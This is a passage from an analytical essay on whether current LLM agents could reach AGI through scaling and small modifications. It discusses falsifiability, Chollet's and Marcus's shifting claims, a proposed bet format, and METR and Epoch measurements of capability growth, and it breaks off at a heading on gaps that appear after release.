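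There are few independent results on Brumby itself. Hugging Face's *Brumby-14B-Base-GGUF* documents a third party's adaptation of it to run in other software. The adaptation confirms that the design works as described but adds no benchmark scores. The fixed state takes up about 1.4 GB, according to the same page. An ordinary attention cache for a network of this shape takes about 160 kilobytes per token in the usual 16-bit format, so Brumby saves memory only on texts longer than about 9,000 tokens. Manifest AI advertises speeds hundreds of times higher than attention on long texts, but says the released version doesn't yet include the fast code.

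Research gives some reason to doubt how well the mechanism handles long texts. *Conformal Transformations for Symmetric Power Transformers* (2025) tested an earlier form and found that it fell further behind ordinary attention as the training texts grew longer. The effect was much stronger with the setting that Brumby uses than with a larger state. The earlier form lacked the fading factor g, which may reduce the problem. *Scaling Context Requires Rethinking Attention* (2025), which introduced power attention, reports a more encouraging result. It found that windowed attention learned less from its input than linear attention with a state of the same size. This need not contradict the Microsoft-led result, which concerns finished transformers with little or no retraining, because the models in the power attention paper had these layers from the start of training.

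Classifying Brumby by its parts list gives opposite answers. Barnett allows kernelised attention, which arguably includes Brumby's power retention. Manifest AI calls the model "completely attention-free" and a true recurrent network, which would make it a new kind of system under the majority rule. But the company also describes the architecture as "familiar Transformer-style", so its own descriptions don't settle the classification, and the third party's page calls power retention a novel attention mechanism.

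Brumby is closely related to a transformer because most of its weights began as Qwen's. The change in architecture lowered quality on most tests, so its compute-equivalent gain in those areas is below 1. Its main advantage is that it needs less compute to process long texts. The converted model kept Qwen's ability on short mathematics problems but did worse on harder knowledge and programming tests, and no one involved has reported a safety test.

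Brumby weakens the common argument that attention in its original form defines what kind of system an LLM is. A company replaced every attention layer in Qwen, a transformer, and kept most of its short-task ability for $4,000. Much of what Qwen learned must therefore lie in the rest of the network, or in weights that work with either kind of layer. Whether agents would also keep their ability on long tasks is still an open question. A coding agent's prompt can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and none of Brumby's published scores come from a task of that length.

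## How redefining the system makes a claim impossible to refute

Brumby counts as a transformer under Matthew Barnett's list of parts, but its makers call it completely attention-free. If a model like it became the first AGI, people who expect present systems to get there and people who expect a new paradigm could both honestly claim to have been right, because few of them have said beforehand how they would classify such a model.

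### What a failed attempt proves

Let M be the set of small modifications, and let W(m) mean that a current agent with modification m would be an AGI. Optimists and sceptics then claim, respectively,

∃m ∈ M: W(m)  and  ∀m ∈ M: ¬W(m).

Optimists think some small modification would let current LLM agents scale to AGI, and sceptics think none would, so exactly one side is right. But developers can only test particular modifications. If one worked, it would prove the optimists right and the sceptics wrong. If one failed, there would always be another to try, so experiments can never prove the sceptics right.

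Karl Popper described this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934). One white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black, but no number of black ravens refutes the claim that a white one exists somewhere. Popper concluded that a claim that something exists, with no limit on where or when, is not scientific. It becomes testable once someone says where and when to look. A deadline makes the claim about AGI testable in the same way. If someone claims that some small modification will produce AGI before 2036, and none has by then, the claim is false.

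Repeated failure is also evidence, even without a deadline. Suppose someone gives the optimists' claim a probability of 50%, and thinks that each serious attempt would have an independent 10% chance of success if the claim were true. After n failures, the probability should be

0.5 × 0.9ⁿ / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ),

which is about 11% after twenty. The claim has then lost most of its support, although nobody has refuted it. But this works only if the person settled on the 10% before the attempts. Someone who decides after each failure that the attempt never had a real chance can stay at 50% for ever.

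Both sceptics and optimists can protect their claims by redefining terms. After a modification has worked, a sceptic can say that it was not small, or that the result is no longer an LLM agent. If sceptics always say this, no success will ever count against their view. An optimist can make success too easy by calling every addition small or by lowering the standard for AGI.

### When a new definition is legitimate

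Popper listed changes of definition among the tricks that save a theory from refutation. Europeans who believed that all swans were white could have kept that belief by refusing to call Australia's black birds swans. Popper allowed such changes, but he insisted that a theory with new definitions is a new theory and must be tested again from the start.

Another philosopher, Antony Flew, gave the trick its popular name, "no true Scotsman", in *Thinking About Thinking* (1975). In his story, a Scotsman reads about a crime in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads that a man from Aberdeen has done something worse. Instead of withdrawing the claim, he says that no *true* Scotsman would do it. The Aberdeen case refutes the original claim, but no case could refute the amended one, because anyone who commits such a crime no longer counts as a true Scotsman.

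People also change definitions for good reasons, when they learn something. In 1970, Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science who built on Popper's work, proposed judging a revision by whether it predicts anything new and whether some of those predictions come true. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where it should be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that position. Urbain Le Verrier, who had made one of the calculations, later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it didn't exist. It was still a respectable idea because astronomers could work out where to look for the planet and check whether it was there. If Le Verrier had then claimed that Vulcan was invisible,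 failing to see it would no longer have counted against the idea.

In a dispute about AI, it matters whether someone recorded the current wording of their claim before the result was known, and whether any result that could still occur would prove it wrong.

### Chollet before and after o3

The best-documented case is that of François Chollet, who created the first ARC benchmark. On 11 June 2024, while he was an AI researcher at Google, he helped launch a prize of about $1 million for solving it. In an interview the same day, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel argued in favor of LLMs and pressed him to say what would change his mind.

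Chollet described an LLM as a big "interpolative memory" that stores millions of small programs from its training data and fetches whichever one fits the prompt. More scale adds skills, but he reserves the word "intelligence" for the ability to handle tasks a system was not prepared for. ARC puzzles are meant to require this ability, since each one is new and needs only the kind of knowledge a small child has.

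He committed himself to several things that other people could later check:

- He was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would score 80% within a year.
- If one did, people would have to look at how. Training on millions of similar puzzles would be memorisation.
- Patel asked whether a model that scored 80% would put AI on track for AGI. Chollet answered "Quite possibly, yes", provided that its training had not tried to anticipate the test puzzles.
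- LLMs needed to become part of a different kind of system. Its outer structure would be a search over programs, and deep learning would suggest the next step and judge how well the search was going.
- Giving the system a code interpreter would be "legitimate".

Patel also said that his friends who expected AGI within a couple of years agreed that scale was not enough. They wanted to add reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for reasoning that ended in a correct answer, and they thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet thought this was the hard and unobvious part, and that scaling up the memory was the easy part. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises a talk he gave two months later, in which he argued that LLMs only appeared to be improving in their weak areas because of superficial and brittle fixes.

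On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) announced the results of OpenAI's new reasoning model, o3. The model scored 75.7% on 100 unpublished puzzles at about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, at about $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. Chollet wrote the analysis, according to the programmer Willison's weblog (2024).

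The threshold of 80% lies between these two scores. Chollet and Patel had agreed on that threshold but had not discussed how much could be spent on running the model, so whether o3 passed depended on which spending limit was applied.

It is also unclear whether o3 met the condition about training. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training set, or about 300 puzzles. That is far fewer than the millions that Chollet had called cheating, and he had accepted in June that some practice with the format was fair. But OpenAI gave no further details, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training.

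Chollet called o3 a genuine breakthrough and said that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered, but he did not conclude that LLMs were on track for AGI. He argued that GPT-4 could not have reached these scores with more computing, so the result proved that "architecture is everything". He described o3 as a form of program search guided by deep learning, the approach he had recommended in June. In his account, the "programs" were chains of thought, and o3 searched among them for one that solved the puzzle, presumably using another model to evaluate them. He acknowledged that this was speculation, because OpenAI had not published how o3 worked.

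He then named two differences from his own proposal. First, o3 wrote its programs in ordinary language and an LLM carried them out, so it could not check whether an answer was right just by running the program. Second, o3 could not teach itself to write and judge such programs, as DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself board games by playing against itself, and depended on examples of reasoning from human experts.

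The general idea was on record beforehand. Chollet had named guided program search as the way forward six months earlier. Jack Cole, a competitor in an earlier ARC contest, had scored 35% with a small language model that he trained further on each test puzzle, and in June Chollet called that "effectively a form of program synthesis". So Chollet did not invent the category to explain o3 away. He had also said in June that even a fair solution would not necessarily be AGI.

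But he had not said that a language model writing out its reasoning would count as program search. The system he described in June was mostly search, with deep learning inside it, while o3 is, as far as outsiders know, mostly a language model. The change behind o3 also resembles what Patel's friends expected. OpenAI released o1, the first model of this type, only three months after the interview, so the optimists better predicted how difficult the missing step would be.

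A month after o3 appeared, DeepSeek released R1 and published its methods. An early version learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without human examples of reasoning, so the second of Chollet's differences did not hold for reasoning models in general. R1 also writes a single chain of thought, with no separate search procedure or evaluator. This makes "program search" a less precise description of reasoning models than it first seemed, although R1 scored far lower than o3 on ARC and its design doesn't show how o3 worked.

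Chollet does better on Lakatos's question, because his revised view led to a new prediction that turned out to be right. In the same analysis, he predicted that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version due in 2025, even at high compute. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which was not quite the same model, scored around 3%.

His later remarks are harder to assess. On 6 January 2025, in a passage that Willison quotes, Chollet wrote that passing the first ARC benchmark shows "non-zero fluid intelligence" but is little indication of how close a system is to human intelligence. The previous June he had said that a fair solution would probably be "a huge milestone on the way to AGI". The two statements are compatible, since a system could reach that milestone and still be far from AGI. But he seems to have attached less importance to the benchmark once a machine had passed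 it, and the phrase "on track for AGI" was too vague for anyone to hold him to it.

He also offered a general criterion in December 2024, writing that AGI will be here when nobody can any longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This criterion has the same logical form as the sceptics' claim about modifications. Finding one such task is enough to show that AGI has not arrived, but repeated failures to find one cannot show that it has. Unless the search has a time limit, a sceptic can always ask for one more benchmark.

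### Marcus and Claude Code

Gary Marcus faced the same choice about an agent rather than a model. Claude Code's source code leaked in the spring of 2026. That April, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line function in a file called print.ts that consists largely of IF-THEN rules, with 486 branch points nested up to twelve levels deep. He called Claude Code "NOT a pure LLM" and said it was better because it was neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with programs that follow explicit rules. In a later post, Marcus counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code.

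He presents this as the vindication of views he has held for 25 years. The dated record is as follows:

- 2001. In *The Algebraic Mind* he argues that people manipulate symbols and apply rules to variables, and that many neural networks of the time could not do so. The book is about the human mind and does not propose a design for AI products.
- 2018. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* he writes that researchers should keep deep learning, as one tool among many.
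- 2020. *The Next Decade in AI* calls for hybrids of neural networks and symbols as a starting point, to which developers should add more knowledge, better reasoning and models of the world.
- 2022. In *Deep learning is hitting a wall*, as Marcus later summarised it, he argues that scaling LLMs alone will not lead to AGI and that developers will need to start including symbolic tools.

Marcus supported hybrids before he saw Claude Code, and he deserves credit for being early on the broad thesis that neural networks would need symbolic partners. He has said explicitly that he does not see the companies' use of harnesses as a failure on their part. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls the approach a starting point and "not a panacea".

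Marcus did not settle in advance how much of a system has to be symbolic before it counts as neurosymbolic. Backlist's *LLMs have been enhanced with “neurosymbolic techniques” (aka tools)* reposts the reply that LLMs have had tools since at least WebGPT in 2021. Lecture slides from UNC Charlotte use the term as widely as Marcus does, under the heading "LLMs with Tools are Neuro-Symbolic". But WebGPT appeared a few months before Marcus's 2022 article, so if a text-only browser is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, developers had already started doing what he said they would need to start doing.

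He could reply that he meant something narrower, in which explicit symbols do part of the reasoning, but then print.ts is weak evidence. Programmers who commented on his article objected that code of this kind organises calls to the model and handles its output, while the model does the reasoning. Counting lines or branches can't show which description is right. Testing that would require removing or replacing the code and seeing which abilities disappeared.

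If "symbolic" is given its widest meaning, the claim that pure LLMs will not reach AGI has no content. Every LLM needs some ordinary code to turn text into tokens and to pick the next token from the model's probabilities. If that code counts as symbolic, nobody has ever run a pure LLM. The claim would then be true only because no system could count as a counterexample, as in Flew's "no true Scotsman" example.

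Marcus's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM, 2025) discusses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of discs between pegs. Claude solved fewer than 80% of the towers with seven discs and almost none with eight. Marcus found this embarrassing, since a first-year student can write a program that solves the puzzle. But an agent with a code interpreter can also write and run that program. Marcus treats such a success as evidence for neurosymbolic AI, even though he counts the failure without tools against LLMs.

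This position is consistent as long as "LLM" always means the trained model alone, the narrowest of the four system boundaries. It could also be refuted, because a model that reliably solved tall towers without tools would count against it. But no agent's success can count against it, and the dispute over current systems is largely about agents. Someone who expects AGI from the successors of Claude Code may expect the same thing as someone who expects it from neurosymbolic systems in Marcus's wide sense.

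Marcus's claim about causes is more substantive, and it can be checked against existing evidence. Like Claude Code, Auto-GPT wrapped a model in ordinary code, but it was far less capable. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, with much the same memory features. Better models evidently account for a large share of the progress, but so do better harnesses, since Sol's score depended heavily on its harness. The evidence supports Marcus's view that the symbolic parts matter, but counts against his explanation when it leaves out the model's training.

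He also predicts that the other three parts of his 2020 programme will arrive "in time". He gives no date and doesn't describe what their arrival would look like, so this is another claim that events could confirm but never refute. Whether those parts are needed is a separate question that depends on what agents can do without them.

### How optimists do the same

Optimists can broaden the definition of "LLM" as easily as sceptics can narrow it. Patel's friends avoided this in June 2024 by naming an addition, reinforcement learning on reasoning, and saying roughly when it would come. An optimist's claim becomes impossible to refute when the list of additions stays open. Suppose the AGI of 2034 has a memory that changes its weights every night, a separate simulator of the physical world and a transformer that turns its conclusions into English. An optimist could call it an LLM with a few extras.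 One defender of LLMs in the debate over ARC spoke of models "descended from" the current paradigm, but nearly every future system will descend from it in some sense, because engineers reuse what works.

It can also be unclear which claim the optimists are making. In a discussion titled *LLMs won't lead to AGI*, a sceptic admitted to having been "a bit loose with language" about LLMs and AI systems in general, and added that much of the case for working on AI safety assumes that the current paradigm plus scale is all you need. Because o3 needed a new kind of training, it counts against the optimists if they believed that, but it is a success for them if they believed what Patel reports. Settling this requires finding out who said what before December 2024, which the score can't show.

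A second method is to lower the standard for AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived or was imminent with GPT-6 Astra. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser describes how the meaning of the term has slipped. Researchers used to redraw the line between machine and human after each advance, such as in chess, to keep the two apart, but AI companies now have reasons to erase it.

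Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had already been reached. Agüera y Arcas separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. He counts even the first LLMs as general, though they were barely articulate, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. This is a coherent use of the word "general", and he used it this way years before Astra. But it makes the claim that current agents could become AGI true without any modification to them, and it leaves open whether they will ever do a lawyer's job.

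Others have raised the standard. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who promoted the term early on, told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. A fully human-level system could fit that description, so this complaint by itself sets the bar above people. Goertzel also says that Astra lacks a creative spark, which is a different complaint. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. This objection is about how a system learns, so no level of performance would answer it.

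Patel gives a good example of the third method, which is to blame failures on something missing around the model. Shortly before the interview he showed an ARC puzzle to friends who worked in machine learning. They said that of course an LLM could solve it, so they gave ChatGPT a screenshot, and it missed the pattern. Patel told Chollet that he had found believers' explanations for such failures "somewhat contrived", and then tried several of them out:

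- The models could not see the grids properly, and models trained on images from the start would do much better.
- They had fewer than a trillion weights, while a brain has perhaps 10 to 30 trillion synapses.
- Nobody had tried hard enough to prompt the best models or to build software around them.

These explanations were specific about what was missing, so later results could count for or against them. The explanation about images was weakened when GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained on text, images and sound together, reached only 5%, and o3 later succeeded with the puzzles given as text. The explanation about software was better supported, since Ryan Greenblatt reported 50% on the public puzzles within days, though part of that result was his own work. The explanation about the number of weights remains hard to judge because OpenAI does not publish that number for its newer models.

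OpenAI's complaint about the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of how to blame a harness for an agent's failures. The company named two settings and published the score with both turned on, so anyone could see how much of the failure they explained, and that most of it remained. If someone says only that the *right* harness would fix an agent's failures, no experiment can refute that claim. Adding more components to a harness also doesn't always help, since Liu found that adding every component to a small agent lowered its scores.

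### Defining AGI by its inner workings

All these moves concern how to classify a result. Some people go further and define AGI by what happens inside the system, which makes results matter much less.

One writer in an online debate compared general intelligence to a mathematical function and LLMs to a Taylor polynomial, a simpler formula that approximates the function near one point but can be very inaccurate further away. On this view, humans use the correct algorithm for general intelligence, and other algorithms may approximate it. An approximation could be extremely capable, perhaps enough to wipe out humanity, and still not be AGI. Another participant doubted that there is a single correct algorithm. On that view, there are many ways of thinking, with different strengths, and "general" is a loose summary of several of them.

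A definition based on inner workings is sound in principle. Biologists can classify whales as mammals despite their shape because they know how to look inside a whale. But nobody can say exactly what the algorithm for general intelligence is, or knows how to find it inside a large network. So in practice the definition rules out success on tasks as evidence without providing another test. A system could pass the Forecasting Research Institute's test in every occupation, and a defender of this view could still call it an approximation.

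The writer does make some predictions that people could check. He expects approximations to use computing power much less efficiently, to be brilliant at some problems and worse than a toddler at others, and to need help from a real general intelligence to open up new fields. He also expects a difference in time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it completes at a stated success rate. If LLMs are acquiring real generality, he thinks horizons will quite likely start to grow faster than exponentially, and if they are not, growth may continue at its present rate. These predictions make his view partly testable, although he offers them as tendencies and gives no figure that would prove him wrong.

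Chollet's view has a milder form of the same problem. He judges intelligence by behaviour, but only on tasks for which the system had no preparation. Applying this test requires knowing what was in the training data, which companies keep secret, so a sceptic can always suspect that a model had seen something similar. Patel asked him to imagine that AI had replaced every remote worker by learning from recordings of their screens. Chollet replied that memorisation could automate almost anything that did not change, which means that even this outcome would not prove him wrong.

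But Chollet also made testable predictions. He told Patel that an LLM posing as a programmer would be found out "probably on the first day", because software development is full of new problems. He also predicted that there would be more software engineers in five years, which can be checked in June 2029. Neither prediction depends on what is inside the model. Coding agents have since come into wide use, which at least casts doubt on the first prediction, though it is not clear how much unfamiliar work an agent would have to do alone to refute it.

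In a related debate, someone asked a sceptic what observation would show he was wrong. He proposed having the model learn a new board game, about as complex as chess, from a written explanation of the rules. He expected a system that was not yet an AGI to play worse than an average person who was also new to the game. But he said he could not be confident that he would accept the result, because people would have to agree on how complex the game was and how much it differed from known games. He hoped for tests of the model's internals. Without them, he mostly expected overwhelming evidence to arrive before any external test convinced him.

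He is more candid than most people in this dispute, and he faces a real difficulty, because it is hard to know which tasks are truly new to a system when nobody understands how it works. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 partly resemble his proposal, and Astra did very well on them with OpenAI's own memory features. He could fairly object that these games are much simpler than chess. Still, someone who cannot name a result that would change his mind cannot expect a model's failure on a test to persuade others, because he has told them that its success would have meant little.

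### A form for a claim that can fail

Bets with written terms avoid much of this problem if the terms cover the points people later disagree on. Chollet and Patel had a benchmark, a score and a rough date, but no limit on cost and no one to decide whether the training was fair. The table has a row for each of these, and for the boundary and the permitted changes. The numbers in it are examples, and an optimist or a sceptic might prefer others.

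| Entry | An optimist's claim | A sceptic's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A trained model and one general harness, including notes that the agent writes. Nobody gives it more instruction than a new colleague would get. | The same |
| Permitted changes since November 2026 | More training of existing kinds, and harness changes that apply to every task. Hybrids count if at least one layer in ten uses ordinary attention. No training after release. | The same |
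| Resources | Any amount for training. Running costs of up to five times a professional's pay. | Any amount for training. Up to $50 per puzzle. |
| Test | In each of 20 desk occupations drawn by lot, the agent beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 45 of 50 tasks written after its release. | Within three months of an agent's release, designers can write 100 new puzzles on which untrained adults average at least 85% and the agent scores under 50%. |
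| Date | Some agent passes by 31 December 2032. | This holds for every agent the judges select up to 31 December 2029. |
| Judge | Three people, one chosen by each side and the third by those two. They see the agent's design in confidence and compare work without knowing who did it. | The same three, who select two leading agents a year before anyone has tested them. |
| The claim is false if | No agent has passed by the date, for any reason. | The designers fail with even one of the selected agents. |

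The optimist's test adapts the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. The last row matters most for the optimist, who could otherwise excuse a failure by saying that the money ran out or that a better harness was nearly ready. The sceptic's test adds a time limit to Chollet's criterion from December 2024, so the designers can fail. The $50 limit is ten times what ARC Prize paid people per puzzle. It would have settled which of o3's scores counted, by allowing the 75.7% and excluding the 87.5%.

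Both claims could be true. An agent might outperform professionals at desk work in 2032 even though, up to 2029, designers could always find puzzles that ordinary adults could solve and the best agents could not. In that case the optimist and the sceptic would have been talking about different abilities. To bet against each other, they would need to take opposite sides on the same column.

Either of them may still revise an entry later, for instance to allow training after release. Under Popper's rule, the revised claim is then a new one with its own date. The old claim stays on the record unchanged, and if it was lost, it still counts as lost.

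## The argument that present agents need only scale and small changes

The optimist's side of such a bet is only worth taking if there is a good case that some agent will pass the test. The usual case extrapolates from the past few years and has four premises:

- Capability has risen steadily, and developers achieved this with additions of a kind they are still making, such as more training, new stages of training, tools and better harnesses.
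- The rise has not slowed.
- The things agents still can't do resemble things they couldn't do a few years ago and now can.
- Computing power, data and money will last long enough for developers to close the remaining gaps.

The argument is inductive. People who make it claim that similar gaps have closed before, but they don't claim to know how the last ones will close. Some are very confident in the conclusion. Greg Brockman said in Big Technology's interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate over how far text models can go was over, because "it is going to go to AGI". He also put himself at "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World. Brockman runs a company that sells these models, so his confidence is weak evidence by itself.

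### What has risen

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50% horizon, since the success probability at t = h is σ(0) = 1/2. The number β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works, which may be a few minutes.

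In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and in May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at "at least 16 hours". The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days on the task set that METR introduced in January and 165 days on the previous set. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, so the measured pace depends partly on the choice of tasks.

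The research institute Epoch AI uses a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Different models have taken different benchmarks, so Epoch fits all the results together with a formula much like METR's:

score of model i on benchmark j ≈ σ(αⱼ · (Cᵢ − Dⱼ)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The units are arbitrary. Epoch set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5. Epoch's tables list GPT-4 at 125.8, o1 at 142.3 and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra at 167. No value of the index corresponds to AGI, so a rising score can't show how far away AGI is.

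Scores on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar games, rose fastest. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize measured Claude Opus 5 at 30.16% in July and Astra at 62.7% in September. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features and needed 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did. That leaves the benchmark almost no room to measure later progress. ARC Prize does not regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the real world.

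These figures firmly support the claim that capability has risen. The best objection is that the rise combines the effects of several inventions and will continue only if developers keep finding more. Epoch found that the best ECI score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, and the main novelty of that year was reinforcement learning on long reasoning, so at least one invention probably changed the slope of the trend. Gary Marcus told an audience in London that the scaling laws are empirical observations like Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, and that Moore's law stopped holding. But engineers kept Moore's law going for about five decades by finding new techniques, so the comparison also shows that such a trend can last a long time without anyone knowing in advance what will sustain it.

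### Whether the rise has slowed

Forecasters who extrapolated these trends have recently tended to guess too low. On 14 January 2026, when the record 50% horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Within weeks Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

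Recent models also seem to have improved by more than just thinking for longer. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra’s 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes on tasks that it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected such horizons to exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate is rough because their tasks are now nearly too easy for Astra, but even the low end of their wider range, 8 minutes, is ahead of their forecast.

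Progress may even have sped up at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models. According to Rodriguez's summary in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI.) Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi accepts the estimate in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, but concedes that the public models alone are also consistent with one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace.

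The measurements are also imprecise. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and had only guessed how long many of them take humans. The top of that interval is 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. METR calls any value above 16 hours on that task set unreliable, so the curve can't show whether progress is slowing for the strongest models of 2026.

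METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. The title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that the models were weaker where the work needed judgment. In one task, the models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

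### Why an 80% horizon is so much shorter

Someone who delegates a job usually wants more than an even chance that it gets done. In METR's curve, σ equals 0.8 when its argument equals ln 4, so

log₂ h₈₀ = log₂ h₅₀ − (ln 4)/β.

If β is small, the curve is flat, and the 80% horizon is therefore far shorter than the 50% horizon. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours, and its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours.

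The gap appears to be wider in real work. OpenAI's success rates for October were 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks twice as long. Putting these rates into METR's formula gives a β of about 0.46 and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. This is a long extrapolation from two points, but it agrees with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which uses a different method. Using the companies' data on tasks their own staff gave to AI, Naam puts the 80% horizon at around 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

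Naam compares these with the horizons predicted by the models' ECI scores. In METR's data, the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the index. The predicted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has given an explanation for part of the gap, which is that its human times come from generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project could be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained. Naam attributes the rest to the choice of tasks, since a benchmark needs tasks that software can grade, and real work is messier.

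A constant 33-fold gap would matter little to the argument, because it amounts to about five doublings. At the recent pace, real work would lag behind the benchmarks by about 20 months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening. In September he read OpenAI's figures for January to July as flat. OpenAI has since published a longer series with a revised method, and he now writes that the 80% horizon grew between June and October, but far more slowly than forecasts based on METR's chart implied.

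This evidence also has a problem, because researchers choose what to delegate. Once an agent can handle easy two-hour jobs, they may start giving it hard ones, so its success rate on two-hour jobs could stay level even as the agent improves. METR's fixed tasks avoid this problem but are less like real work. The premise that the rise has not slowed is therefore well supported for work that a program can check, but in doubt for other work.

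### Unhobbling

The premise about the remaining gaps draws heavily on *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He compared chat models of the time to a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. He thought that such restrictions hid much of what the models could do, and he called removing them "unhobbling". His examples of past unhobbling were human feedback, written reasoning, tools, longer context windows and scaffolding. In METR results that he cited, the GPT-4 base model solved 5% of a set of agent tasks. GPT-4 solved 20% with the post-training it had at release, and nearly 40% with later post-training, tools and scaffolding.

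He also wrote that models still lacked long-term memory and could not use a computer or think about one problem for long. He expected that fixing these problems and scaling up training would produce something like a remote colleague whom a company could hire, and he thought AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". Two of the problems have since seen clear progress. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, three months after he wrote this, and agents now operate ordinary software. Memory has improved less, and the main disputed gap is whether agents can keep learning after training.

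However, the word "unhobbling" assumes part of the conclusion, because it implies that models already have the abilities and only need restrictions removed. That description fits small changes that bring large gains, such as asking a model to reason step by step. It fits reinforcement learning less well now that companies use a substantial share of their training compute for it. If that training mostly creates skills instead of releasing existing ones, agents will become good at the kinds of work developers can train them on, but removing the remaining restrictions will not reveal a general ability.

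### Memory and executive control

Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist who now works on AI alignment, made a more specific proposal in *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* (2023). He compares a bare LLM to a person with two kinds of brain damage. One prevents people from forming memories of particular events, and the other takes away much of their executive control (the ability to set goals, plan, and notice when a plan is failing). People with either kind may still talk fluently and answer hard questions, but they can't carry out a long, complicated project.

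So Herd suggests adding the missing functions around the model. An episodic memory would store what happened and retrieve it when relevant. An executive program, which could consist of prompts to the LLM, would choose the next subgoal, check results and revise the plan. He expects the parts to strengthen one another, since better plans produce experiences worth remembering, and those memories improve later plans. This requires no new kind of network, so it would be a small modification by most of the criteria discussed earlier.

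The analogy assumes that an LLM is a mind with two parts missing, which we don't know. The patient had a whole mind before the injury, so we know that restoring the lost functions would give a competent person. Experience with agents is mixed. Auto-GPT had notes and a planner in 2023 and achieved little. A much stronger model does far worse on ARC-AGI-3 when old turns are dropped from its history. This suggests that Herd was right about which functions matter, but that they help only with a good enough model, which by now does most of the planning itself.

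### Gaps that appear after release

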